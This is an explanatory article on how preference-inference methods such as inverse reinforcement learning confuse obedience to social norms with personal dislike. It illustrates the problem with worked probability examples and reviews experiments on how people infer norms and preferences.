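# Mistaking Compliance with Social Norms for Preference When Machines Infer What People Want

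## Why obeying a rule and disliking something look the same

Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are two families of methods for inferring people's preferences from their actions. Cognitive scientists use inverse planning to model how one person makes sense of another's actions. IRL comes from machine learning, where engineers use it to turn recorded behaviour into goals that a machine can pursue. Both assume that people mostly choose what they value most, so their choices are evidence of what they value.

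People also do or avoid things because a rule requires it. Someone who never sits on a certain bench may find it uncomfortable, or may have neighbours who think nobody should sit there. A program that explains all behaviour by likes and dislikes will mistake obedience to the rule for dislike of the bench, and observing the person for longer may not correct the error.

### Working backwards from a choice

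In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) illustrate inverse planning with a choice of lunch. Alice walks past a Korean food truck and a Lebanese one to reach a Mexican one. An observer assumes that Alice weighs the value of each meal against the effort of getting to it, asks which tastes and beliefs would make her walk sensible, and concludes that she knew about the Mexican truck and prefers its food.

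To reason like this, the observer first needs a rule that leads from wants to actions. The obvious candidate, that people always take the best option, breaks down at the first slip or change of mood. Much of the work therefore uses the softmax rule, under which better options are more probable but no option is certain:

P(a) = exp(R(a)/σ) / Σ exp(R(b)/σ)

R(a) is how much option a is worth to the person, called its reward, and the sum runs over every available option b. The parameter σ sets the amount of noise. When σ is close to zero, the person nearly always takes the best option, and when it is very large, the choice is close to random. For decisions that unfold over many steps, a longer-run value replaces R(a) and adds what the action makes possible later. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists use the same formula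 but interpret it as people taking their best option while also responding to passing influences that the observer cannot see.

Bayes' rule then takes the observer from actions back to rewards:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

The learner starts with a prior, P(R), which is the probability it assigns to each candidate set of rewards before observing anything. It multiplies each prior by the probability that the softmax rule gives to the observed actions under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to one. If two candidates give the observed actions the same probability, the odds between them stay the same as they were in the prior.

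Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, returns a whole distribution over reward functions, while other IRL algorithms pick a single one. People then use the result in new situations. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Roboticists want learned rewards because nobody knows how to write a formula for what counts as a well-cleaned table. Economists have used the behaviour of Danish car buyers, who face one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, to estimate their preferences and predict what they would do under tax rates with little precedent in Denmark. People recover rewards because copying the recorded behaviour is only enough if the situation never changes. An error in the reward that was harmless in the original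 data can therefore cause harm when the reward is used in a new situation.

### What makes something a norm

A social norm is a shared rule that a group expects its members to follow and usually enforces with disapproval or punishment. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) count an instruction as a norm only if enough people in the community follow it and enough of them demand this of each other. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they do not demand it of anyone, so this is a widespread preference rather than a norm like queuing for the coffee.

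Compliance means acting as a norm requires, for whatever reason. Malle, Bello and Scheutz use the word more narrowly, for someone who follows a norm's instruction because others follow and demand it, but an observer who sees only the act can't tell whether that was the reason. Endorsement means privately agreeing that the norm should hold. A person can comply with a norm without endorsing it, and can also break a norm they endorse.

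A sanction is a way others penalise a breach of a norm, such as gossip, ridicule or ostracism. Writers disagree about whether norms require sanctions. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, suggests that social norms may not exist without sanctions of some kind, including guilt and shame. Malle, Bello and Scheutz leave sanctions out of their definition because a community might keep up a norm without ever needing to punish anyone. The second position is more troubling for a learner, because there may be no punishments to observe when everybody obeys a norm.

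Bicchieri also explains what would have to change for the behaviour to change, which makes her account of norms the most useful here. She argues that a social norm rests on two beliefs and a preference that depends on them. The empirical expectation is the belief that enough people in the relevant group conform. The normative expectation is the belief that enough of them think one ought to conform, and may sanction those who do not. A person who holds both beliefs prefers to conform, but may ignore the rule without them. A convention, such as a way of greeting strangers, needs only the empirical expectation, because anyone who wants to coordinate with others already has a reason to do as they do. A habit, such as brushing one's teeth, needs neither belief.

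That list does not include whether the person likes the rule. Bicchieri explicitly distinguishes preferring to conform under such expectations from preferring what the norm stands for, and predicts that when private opinion and normative expectation conflict, behaviour will follow the expectation. In Bicchieri's usage, "preference" covers what someone would choose once the social situation has influenced them. From here on, it means personal reward, which is what an option is worth to someone apart from any norm about it.

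Human observers also confuse the two. Bicchieri describes a group in which most members dislike a norm but nobody dares to speak against it. Each member explains his or her own conformity by social pressure but takes the others' conformity as approval. In effect, each does inverse planning on the others but leaves out the social pressure they face. Psychologists call the result pluralistic ignorance, and it can sustain an unpopular norm.

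Prohibitions are harder to learn than requirements because obeying them produces no visible behaviour. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), points out that when a behaviour is missing, an observer cannot tell whether a prohibition is the reason without finding out what people believe and expect. The same book retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers with strong norms of sharing and returning favours. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help, and hunted alone so that they would meet nobody with a claim on the meat. By avoiding situations in which these norms would apply, the Ik neither followed nor broke them. A learner without the concept of a norm would presumably conclude that they liked being alone and working at night.

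### The bench, with numbers

The confusion has a simple arithmetic form. Let the total reward of an action be its personal reward minus its norm cost, where norm cost is whatever the person loses by breaking a norm, whether through sanctions, shame or a sense of duty:

total reward = personal reward − norm cost

Two people, A and B, pass a bench every day and either sit or stand. Standing has a reward of 0 for both. A dislikes the bench and faces no norm about it, so sitting has a reward of −2 for A. B likes the bench, so sitting has a reward of +1 for B, but B's neighbours disapprove of sitting there, and their disapproval lowers that reward by 3. Sitting in public therefore has a total reward of −2 for both people. With σ set to 1, the softmax rule gives each of them a probability of sitting of exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + 1), or about 0.12.

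| | Personal reward of sitting | Norm cost in public | Total reward in public | Chance of sitting in public | Chance of sitting in private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| B | +1 | 3 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

If a learner watches one of these people without knowing which, both explanations give a probability of 0.88 to standing and 0.12 to sitting. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 whichever the person does, so a learner that started with even odds between the two explanations still has even odds after any number of observations.

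A and B are only two cases out of infinitely many. Under the softmax rule with σ at 1, the logarithm of the odds of sitting equals personal reward minus norm cost, so a learner can estimate that difference from a long public record. After a thousand observations, the estimate is −2, give or take about 0.2. Someone with a personal reward of +5 and a norm cost of 7 would produce the same record. The difference is therefore identifiable, meaning that this kind of data can determine it, but the personal reward and the norm cost are not. A learner that has no term for norm cost will estimate the personal reward itself as −2, and will become more confident in that estimate the longer it watches.

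IRL researchers already know that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, but the bench example adds a further difficulty. Rawat and Rust explain that a common remedy is to fix the reward of one action in each situation and measure the others against it. The example already does this by assuming that standing is worth 0, yet the learner still can't separate liking from the norm. Rawat and Rust also report a proof by Cao and colleagues that watching someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics (how actions lead to outcomes) determines the rewards up to a constant. Moving the bench to the far side of the square changes the walk, but if the neighbours' opinion stays the same, the learner still recovers only the total of liking and norm.

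The learner can make better inferences if it is given the norm cost from another source. Suppose it considers only two possible personal rewards, −2 and +1, equally plausible at the start, and observes someone stand once. If it is told that there is no norm, the probability it assigns to the dislike rises from 0.50 to 0.77. If it is told that the norm cost is 3, that probability rises only to 0.53, because even someone who likes the bench would probably stand. This effect is called explaining away, in which belief in one cause drops when another cause already accounts for what happened.

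People discount a refusal when they know that social discomfort could explain it. Chen and colleagues gave participants 16 short stories about two people and some food, and varied how formal or intimate the relationship was. The researchers' model assumes that people try to avoid social discomfort as well as physical effort, and that intimate pairs feel less of this discomfort. When a couple declined to share a burrito, participants took this as stronger evidence that the two did not want it than when a formally related pair declined. The couple had little awkwardness to avoid, so lack of appetite was the better explanation. Across conditions, the model's predictions correlated with the participants' average judgments at 0.99. A standard inverse-planning model without the discomfort term gave almost the same estimate of desire whatever the relationship. However, discomfort at sharing saliva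 with a colleague involves more than a social norm, and the stories in this part of the study stated the relationship outright. The experiments also do not show how a learner with no prior knowledge would discover that sharing can be uncomfortable.

Private behaviour can help tell the two explanations apart. If nobody is watching and B's norm cost falls to zero, B sits with probability 0.73, while A still sits with probability 0.12. Seeing the person sit once in private therefore multiplies the odds in favour of B's explanation by about 6, which takes a learner who started at 50 per cent to 86 per cent. Seeing the person stand once in private divides those odds by a little more than 3.

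Those figures assume that the penalty for breaking the norm disappears in private, but often it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) notes that people often follow a norm even when they are completely anonymous and have almost no chance of being discovered. If B still feels 2 of the 3 units as guilt when alone, B's chance of sitting in private is 0.27, and seeing B sit once in private multiplies the odds by only about 2.3. If B still feels all 3, private behaviour is as uninformative as public behaviour. The comparison also assumes that privacy changes nothing else. A shy person with no norm to obey might sit only when alone because they dislike being looked at.

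### When the difference starts to matter

Confusing A with B does no harm while a system only has to predict who will sit on the public bench, but it leads to mistakes when the system acts for B somewhere else. An assistant that has learned "−2" from B's public behaviour and then furnishes B's walled garden will leave out a bench that B would have used about three times in four. If B moves to a town where people care less and the norm cost is 1, B will sit half the time, whereas A would sit about one time in twenty under the same norm. If the neighbours at home stop caring altogether, B's public sitting will jump from 0.12 to 0.73, but a forecaster who mistook B for an A will have predicted no change. In that last case, as with the Danish car tax, the forecaster has to predict behaviour without the constraint using only data from when it was in force.

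Treating every refusal as possible compliance with a norm doesn't solve the problem, because the system would keep offering benches to A, who really does dislike them.

A learner could also mistake B's compliance for endorsement. It might correctly detect the rule against sitting, then record that B values the rule. An assistant built on that record could discourage B's guests from sitting. Where most people privately dislike a norm, as in Bicchieri's case of pluralistic ignorance, the assistant would be enforcing a rule that few people want.

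Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) wrote in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* that, without further differentiation, a reinforcement learning agent's reward function would not distinguish other people's personal preferences from the community's norms, and that even sophisticated inverse reinforcement learners do not make the distinction. They offered this as a remark on earlier work, without a proof or an experiment, and it is best read as a claim about what the usual algorithms represent. An engineer could write a reward function with one term for liking and another for norms, but the bench example shows that this alone would not be enough, because public behaviour does not reveal how much belongs in each term. Their remedy is to give the robot an explicit set of norms, collected by asking members of the community what one is supposed to do in a given place and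 then corrected through their feedback. This avoids inferring the rules from behaviour, but it relies on what people can and will report.

Several kinds of evidence can separate a norm from a preference. One is agreement across many people, which *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) treats as the mark of a norm. Other evidence includes sanctions after a breach, whether the same person acts differently in a different group, and how much trouble people take to escape social pressure. It also includes people's own answers about what they want and what they think others expect.

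## Returned trays and litter: inferring a rule shared by several people

If ten strangers all walk past the same bench without sitting down, a shared rule is a more likely explanation than ten separate dislikes that happen to coincide. A learner could not make this comparison from one person's record. Tan and Ong build a set of models on this idea in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*. They treat a norm as one hidden cause that acts on everybody in a setting, and a desire as something that belongs to one person. Anyone present can therefore provide evidence about the norm, but evidence about what a person wants has to come mainly from that person. A desire here is a yes-or-no version of personal reward, meaning that someone either wants an outcome or doesn't.

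### An actor, a judge and three causal models

The models include only two people, an actor and a judge. The actor either complies with a possible norm or doesn't. If the actor doesn't comply, a judge who saw it can object or say nothing. Each person has a desire about the outcome, and the norm may or may not exist. The judge's desire matters because objecting can correct the outcome. Someone who simply likes a tidy restaurant has a reason to ask a stranger to return a tray, so even an objection is ambiguous evidence of a norm.

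Tan and Ong compare three accounts of how a norm (N) might affect a person's desire (D) and action (A):

| Model | Does the norm change what people want? | Does the norm change actions directly? | Probability of one person's desire and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully Connected | Yes | Yes | P(D given N) × P(A given D and N) |
| Joint Effect | No | Yes | P(D) × P(A given D and N) |
| Desire Mediation | Yes | No | P(D given N) × P(A given D) |

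The bench example in the previous section had the Joint Effect structure, since B's liking for the bench stayed the same whatever the neighbours thought. Tan and Ong compare the Joint Effect model to Kant's distinction between desire and duty. They compare Desire Mediation to Hume's view that only desires move people to act, so that a "should" has no effect until it becomes a "want". The Fully Connected model allows both routes. A norm can become part of what someone wants, and it can also restrain people who have not absorbed it. The first route raises the philosophical question of whether a separate preference then remains.

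All three are meant to describe how ordinary people think about norms, so they don't have to be right about what norms are. As a check, Tan and Ong also tried a model with only desires and one with only the norm.

### What the trays could not settle

Tan and Ong recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Every participant read two illustrated stories in random order, one involving an obligation and the other a prohibition. In the obligation story, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant that has a tray return station and leaves the tray on the table. Casey has been watching unnoticed and can ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing. In the prohibition story, Avery drops a crumpled piece of paper in a city street, and Darcy, also unnoticed, can ask Avery to pick it up.

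For each story, the researchers randomly gave each participant one of five sets of questions:

- how likely the norm and the two desires were, and how likely each desire would be with and without the norm
- how likely each action was, given only the person's desire
- how likely each action was, given only the norm
- how likely each action was, given both
- how likely the norm and the desires were, given particular actions

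Between 24 and 51 people answered each set. Tan and Ong used the answers to the first four sets to set the probabilities in their models, then used Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the actions and compared the results with the answers to the fifth set. They therefore tested the models against the inferences of people who had not supplied the probabilities.

Some of the answers bore on the models even before this comparison. Participants thought that people would be more likely to want trays returned if there were a norm about it, which counts against Joint Effect. They also thought that the norm would make a person more likely to return a tray whether or not that person wanted to, which counts against Desire Mediation. That left the Fully Connected model as the favourite, but the correlations with the fifth set of answers were less tidy:

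| Model | Tray story | Litter story |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint Effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire Mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desire only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In the tray story, the desire-only model does exactly as well as the Fully Connected one, and Desire Mediation does best. Someone who had run only this half of the study could have left norms out without lowering the correlation. Tan and Ong call the tray result hard to interpret, and suggest that participants differed too much in how they think about norms for the average responses to favor one model. Many participants were also sure that the norm existed before they saw anyone act, so seeing people comply could raise their estimate only a little.

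The litter story separates the models much better. The desire-only model falls to 0.772 and Desire Mediation to 0.828, against 0.934 for the Fully Connected model. Tan and Ong argue that this is because a prohibition tends to conflict with what people want. Somebody who thinks people should return their trays may well want to return their own, so the norm and the desire predict the same act, and a model can leave one of them out and predict almost as well. But holding on to litter is a nuisance, so it is hard to explain why people do it using a model without a norm against littering.

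An example with invented numbers shows how the models differ. Suppose the probability that a norm against littering exists is 0.50. Under Desire Mediation, suppose 40 per cent of people want to drop their paper if the norm exists and 60 per cent if it doesn't, and everyone does as they want. Seeing someone litter then lowers the norm's probability only to 0.40, because wanting to litter is fairly common either way. In the Fully Connected model, suppose the norm also stops three-quarters of those who want to litter. Littering is then much rarer where the norm exists, and seeing it lowers the norm's probability to 0.14. Under Joint Effect, if half the people want to litter in either case and the norm again stops three-quarters of them, the probability falls to 0.20. The models' errors in the experiment followed the same order. After a breach, Desire Mediation's estimate of the norm's probability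 was well above the participants' estimate, Joint Effect's was somewhat closer, and the Fully Connected model's was closest.

To detect norms, a learner should look for situations where the suspected norm requires something inconvenient. If most people would have done the same thing without the norm, their compliance is very weak evidence that it exists.

When participants supposed that Bailey had returned the tray, they thought it more likely both that there was a norm and that Bailey wanted to return it. This is reasonable after a single act, since either cause would make the act more likely. They also combined evidence from the two people: Bailey's failure to return the tray lowered their estimate that there was a norm, and Casey's objection raised it again.

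But participants in this experiment judged only one actor and one judge, and never saw several people comply. The idea that norms are shared was therefore part of the models, and the experiment tested it only through the judge's reaction.

### Counting the people who avoid something

A small calculation shows what more compliers would add. Suppose the prior probability of a norm against some option is 0.2, and each person independently dislikes the option with probability 0.3. People avoid it if they dislike it or if the norm exists, and otherwise they take it. The probability that n people in a row all avoid it is then

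0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ

The 0.2 is the probability that the norm exists, in which case everyone avoids the option. The other term, 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ, is the probability that there is no norm and all n people happen to dislike the option. Dividing 0.2 by the sum of the two terms gives the probability that the norm exists. The probability that the first person dislikes the option is (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ) divided by the same sum, because if the norm exists, that person still has only a 0.3 chance of disliking it.

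| Avoiders seen | Probability of a norm | Probability that the first person dislikes the option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

After one person avoids the option, dislike is the better explanation. When two more people avoid it, the estimated probability that the first person dislikes it falls from 0.68 to 0.37, although that person has done nothing new. This is explaining away again, but here the learner infers the norm from the other refusals instead of being told about it. As more people avoid the option, the norm becomes almost certain and the estimate falls towards its starting value of 0.30, but not below it. The first person's refusal then gives almost no evidence about whether they would like the option. This is the correct result here, whereas a learner with no concept of a norm would confidently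 record that all five people dislike the option.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, one person taking the option would prove that no norm exists, but real norms survive some breaches. If people who don't dislike the option break the norm one time in five, the norm's probability rises to 0.85 after three people avoid the option and falls back to 0.54 if a fourth takes it. At that point, the learner could learn a lot from a bystander's objection. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) applies similar reasoning to rule learning in simulated societies.

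In *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed observers several members of a group, which Tan and Ong had not done. In each of three experiments, 32 volunteers watched animations of five identical-looking cartoon characters. Four could move, either in a straight line or by jumping, and the fifth did neither. The volunteers then estimated how likely it was that a norm of moving in a straight line applied to the fifth character.

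When one character moved in a straight line and the other three stayed still, the average estimate rose above 0.5. When one moved in a straight line and the other three jumped, it fell below 0.5. People were therefore counting departures from the pattern as well as instances of it. The third experiment also asked whether the fifth character wanted to move in a straight line:

| Share moving in a straight line | Estimated probability of a norm | Estimated probability that the fifth character wants to |
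|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.85 | 0.74 |

Duan and colleagues found that an Independent Effect model, which has the same structure as Joint Effect, predicted the norm judgments best. The Fully Connected model came second, and Desire Mediation failed to predict them. Duan and colleagues offer two reasons why this differs from Tan and Ong's result. Tan and Ong didn't show participants a group, which made it harder to separate a norm from one person's wishes. They also used familiar norms that participants may have already absorbed, whereas Duan's participants had not grown up with a rule about how cartoon shapes should move.

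The estimates in the desire column fit the winning model less well. If each character's desires were independent of the norm and of everyone else's desires, participants could learn nothing about what the fifth character wants by watching the other four. Yet their average estimate rose from 0.55 to 0.74. Participants seem to have assumed either that group members have similar tastes or that a norm makes its followers want to follow it. The model comparison could not detect this because it scored the models only on the norm judgments. Participants also knew from the start that they would be judging group norms, which gave them a reason to look for one.

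People may also explain away less than they should according to the calculation above. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, measure explaining away by how much less probable one cause is when the other is known to be present rather than absent. In the calculation, someone who avoids the option dislikes it with probability 1 if there is no norm and 0.3 if there is one, a gap of 0.7. Among 48 undergraduates who judged simple stories about economics, weather and society, the gap was only about 0.1. Those stories did not state how strong each cause was, so 0.7 is not the correct answer for them. The participants who judged the burrito stories in Chen and colleagues' study also did discount a refusal when awkwardness could explain it. Still, an observer who explains away this weakly would keep attributing dislikes to people after the evidence for a norm had become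 overwhelming.

Dettki and colleagues tested more than 20 language models, and most explained away more strongly than the students did. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) reports the same for 24 of 30 models. However, the prompts gave the models both possible causes, whereas an observer of real behaviour has to think of the norm first. In *NormGym* (2026), which tests how language-model agents pick up norms through interaction, the agents' beliefs about the norm hardly improved after they saw others comply.

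### Tastes that people share

The avoider calculation assumes that people's dislikes are independent. If those dislikes have a common source, people can all avoid the same thing without a norm. For example, everyone avoids spoiled food, and they would do so even if nobody had ever disapproved of eating it.

Bicchieri calls this kind of pattern a custom. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of *Norms in the Wild*, she defines a custom as behaviour that people prefer because it meets their needs, whatever others do or expect. People put up umbrellas when it rains because they all want to stay dry. She adds that the same practice can be a custom in one population and a social norm in another, and that the difference matters to anyone who wants to change it. People may drop a custom when they learn of a better way to meet the need, but to drop a norm they must also change what they expect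 of each other.

Observing several people is much weaker evidence of a norm if they might all share an aversion. Suppose the probability of a norm is 0.2, the probability of a shared aversion is 0.2, and the probability of neither is 0.6, in which case each person dislikes the option with probability 0.3 as before. After three avoiders, the probability of a norm is 0.48, compared with 0.90 when the calculation left out shared aversions. It can never pass 0.50, however many people the learner watches, because everybody would avoid the option under either a norm or a shared aversion. The estimate that the first person dislikes the option now falls only from 0.76 after one avoider to 0.66 after three. Watching many people rules out coincidence, but the learner still can't tell whether the group is following a norm or dislikes the option, just as it couldn't for one person in the bench example.

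People from very different cultures can share tastes. In *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026) asked 394 people to rate 11 smells. The participants were Hadza from the Tanzanian savannah, Dani from the highlands of Papua, Pakistanis from around Lahore and Scots from Stirling. The four groups ranked the smells in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs of groups, and all four put fish last. A norm would be a strange explanation for that agreement.

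This suggests comparing groups, since a biological aversion should turn up everywhere while many norms hold only within one community. But the same data show that this test has limits. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Hadza gave the smell of fish an average of about 48 and the Pakistanis about 14, and people gave higher ratings to smells they knew. Kowal and colleagues suspect that diet explains some of these differences, although they did not measure what people ate. If they are right, a group that eats the same food can come to share tastes that its neighbours lack, and those tastes would look just like a local rule to an outsider.

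Human learners also interpret agreement in more than one way, and in two studies they took it as evidence of shared taste. Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues, in *When Choices Are Not Personal*, showed preschoolers one or two demonstrators choosing objects. The children took one demonstrator's choices as a personal preference. When two demonstrators made the same choice, the children expected others of the same kind to share the preference, but not those of a different kind. Vélez and Gweon, in *Preschoolers use minimal statistical information about social groups to infer the preferences*, found that four- and five-year-olds and adults readily infer a new person's preferences from information about that person's group.

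Other experiments found that people infer rules from agreement. Zhao, Baron and Hamlin (2016), in *Using Behavioral Consensus to Learn about Social Conventions in Early Childhood*, report that children between two and five become increasingly sensitive to consensus as a sign of a convention, as adults are. Children can also infer a rule from a mere difference between groups. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* extends research on this tendency from the United States to China. In this research, children learn that an invented group called the Hibbles listens to one kind of music and another called the Glerks listens to a different kind. They tend to conclude that a Hibble should listen to Hibble music. A machine that reasoned like this would enforce a common taste as a rule, which is the opposite of the mistake in the bench example.

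Engineers face the same choice when they learn safety rules from demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes methods that infer a single constraint shared by several experts who are pursuing different rewards. In Lindner and colleagues' version, the learner may only copy the experts' behaviours or mix them, and must treat anything else as unsafe. This is cautious, but it rules out things the experts simply didn't want to do along with things they knew were forbidden.

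A shared rule is easier to infer when the demonstrators have different goals, so *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) combines demonstrations of several tasks. Someone who is late for a train and still walks round the lawn is better evidence of a rule than someone out for a stroll, because the late person has more to lose from the detour. But if everyone in town hated wet shoes enough to miss a train over them, the learner would wrongly infer a rule against walking on the grass.

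## A paid worker's choices: separating duty from liking

A job is in one respect an easier case than a crowd walking round a lawn, because observers usually know what the job requires. A bus passenger knows that the driver has to stop when somebody rings the bell. But the passenger doesn't know how the driver feels about driving, or whether the driver would be there without the wages.

Baker, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences about agents*, studied how people make this kind of judgment. Their participants watched a cartoon freelance worker choose one task an hour for four hours, each time from a pair drawn from four possible tasks. Two of the four tasks paid a fixed sum and the other two paid nothing, and participants knew from the start which were paid. After seeing the choices, they rated how much the worker cared about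 the job, from 0 to 10, and how much the worker liked each task, from −10 to 10.

### One set of choices, many explanations

Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with a Bayesian model that gives paid tasks a bonus:

total reward of a paid task = personal reward + role reward

total reward of an unpaid task = personal reward

The role reward is what the worker gains from doing the job, and is the same for both paid tasks. The equation has the same form as the bench equation, but with a bonus for the expected act instead of a penalty for the disapproved one. In a choice between a paid and an unpaid task, a bonus of 0.8 on the paid task has the same effect as a penalty of 0.8 on the unpaid one. The pressure is gentler than the neighbours' disapproval, though, since a freelancer who turns down a paid task presumably loses only the fee.

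The model starts by treating all personal rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, and likewise all role rewards between 0 and 1. Because a role reward can't be negative, the model leaves out workers who avoid paid tasks because they resent the job. It assumes that workers choose by the softmax rule. Baker and colleagues set the softmax parameter to 0.4, after a pilot experiment in which values from 0.1 to 0.7 made little difference. If the parameter works like σ in the bench example, a worker picks a task worth 0.4 more than the alternative about 73 per cent of the time.

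To reason backwards, the model draws 10,000 sets of rewards at random from these ranges. It weights each set by the probability that the set gives to the four observed choices, and the weighted averages are its estimates. Because the priors are flat, they don't favour one set over another, and Bayes' rule reduces to

P(role reward, personal rewards | choices) ∝ P(choices | role reward, personal rewards)

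In one of the choice patterns, the worker picks the test-tube task, which is paid, whenever it comes up, but picks the unpaid painting task over the paid microscope task. Perhaps the worker likes test tubes best and painting second. Or perhaps the worker cares about the job but can't stand the microscope. The figures below are invented, but they fall within the model's ranges:

| | Doesn't care about the job | Cares about the job |
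|---|---|---|
| Role reward | 0 | 0.8 |
| Personal reward of test tubes | 0.8 | 0 |
| Personal reward of the microscope | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Personal reward of painting | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of choosing test tubes over painting, in the job | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Same chance after leaving the job | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The total rewards are the same in both columns: 0.8 for test tubes, −0.2 for the microscope and 0.4 for painting. Both explanations, and every split in between, therefore give the same probability for each choice. If these totals were known exactly, the model's estimate would be the midpoint, with a role reward of 0.4 and personal rewards of 0.4 for test tubes and −0.6 for the microscope. The choice of the midpoint comes entirely from the ranges the researchers assumed. If they had let personal rewards go as low as −2, the estimated role reward would have been 0.5.

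When both available tasks are paid, the role reward applies to both and cancels out, so the choice between test tubes and the microscope is good evidence of which one the worker prefers. But the learner can't tell from choices made on the job how much the worker likes paid tasks in general. The last row of the table shows what would help. Baker and colleagues plan to ask participants what a worker will do after leaving the role, which would test whether people distinguish the role from the worker's own desires.

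### People count choices

The researchers also tried two much simpler models. Ratio counting divides the number of times the worker chose a task by the number of times it was available, while frequency counting uses only the first number. A worker who chooses test tubes all three times they are available scores 1 by ratio and 3 by frequency, while a worker who chooses them the only time they are available scores 1 on both. Both models estimate how much the worker cares about the job by counting choices of paid tasks.

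In the first experiment, 50 adults in the United States judged 21 sets of choices. All three models correlated highly with the average ratings, and the differences between them were not significant, partly because the models mostly agreed with one another. So for the second experiment, Baker and colleagues searched 1,365 possible sets for 20 on which the Bayesian model's estimates had almost no correlation with either counting model's. Another 50 people then judged these sets.

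| Model | Correlation with ratings, first experiment | Correlation with ratings, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Ratio counting | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Frequency counting | 0.92 | 0.95 |

When the models disagreed, people's ratings followed the number of choices very closely, and the Bayesian model's correlation was not significantly different from zero.

Frequency counting gives a paid and an unpaid task the same score if the worker chose them equally often, but participants tended to rate the paid task as less liked, apparently because they recognised that pay accounted for some of those choices. Within two of the larger groups of tasks chosen equally often, the Bayesian model's estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.71 and 0.75, largely because the model makes the same distinction between paid and unpaid tasks. In the other large groups the correlations were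 small. Baker and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

They suggest that people may start from a count and then refine it with something like Bayesian reasoning, or that they may use a cleverer way of counting. Either would save effort, but a count ignores what the worker turned down. Choosing test tubes adds one to the count whether the alternative was a task the worker obviously hates or a favourite. Someone who often does an unpleasant duty because the alternatives are worse will therefore seem to like it, even if the count is discounted for pay. If an engineer used people's ratings as the correct answers when training a system to recognise preferences, the system would learn to make the same mistake.

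The second experiment probably exaggerates the harm of counting choices, because the researchers chose its 20 sets for being unusual. Across all 1,365 sets, the Bayesian and frequency models correlated at 0.74. The workers were also fictional, so nobody can check which model came closer to what they liked.

### Why breaking a norm is better evidence

Uttich and Lombrozo (2010) argue in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions* that counting choices is a mistake when a norm applies, because it treats every choice as equally good evidence. Academic custom explains why a speaker at a graduation ceremony wears a billowy black gown, so an observer would be wrong to conclude that the speaker must love such gowns. But if someone wears the same outfit to a café, an observer can reasonably infer something about that person's mind, such as a wish to look scholarly or a mistaken belief that it is graduation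 day. A norm gives everyone a reason to conform, so conforming reveals little about any one person, whereas breaking the norm requires a reason strong enough to outweigh it.

In the bench example, with a norm cost of 3, seeing someone stand is almost no evidence that they dislike the bench, but seeing someone sit raises the probability that they like it from 0.50 to 0.95. With no norm, sitting would raise it only to 0.86, so the neighbours' disapproval makes sitting better evidence of liking. This evidence is scarce, though, because even people who like the bench rarely break the norm.

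Uttich and Lombrozo developed the argument to explain a puzzle about how people judge intentions. In a story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will harm the environment, and says he doesn't care about the environment. Of Knobe's participants, 82 per cent said he harmed it intentionally. When the programme would help the environment and the chairman was just as indifferent, only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally. Some researchers concluded that moral disapproval affects how people judge others' mental states. Uttich and Lombrozo thought the participants were responding to evidence, because the harmful decision breaks a norm and so reveals the chairman's priorities, while the helpful one doesn't.

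To test this, they kept the harm the same and changed the norm. The programme had a 25 per cent chance of harming the environment, and the harm always happened. Some participants read that the industry standard allowed programmes with a risk below 45 per cent, so the chairman was within it. Others read that the limit was 5 per cent, so he was breaking it. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how appropriate it was to say that he harmed the environment intentionally. In the first run, with 25 people in each condition, the difference was too small to be significant. With 431 people, the average was 4.96 when he broke the standard and 4.42 when he kept to it, a difference of only about half a point.

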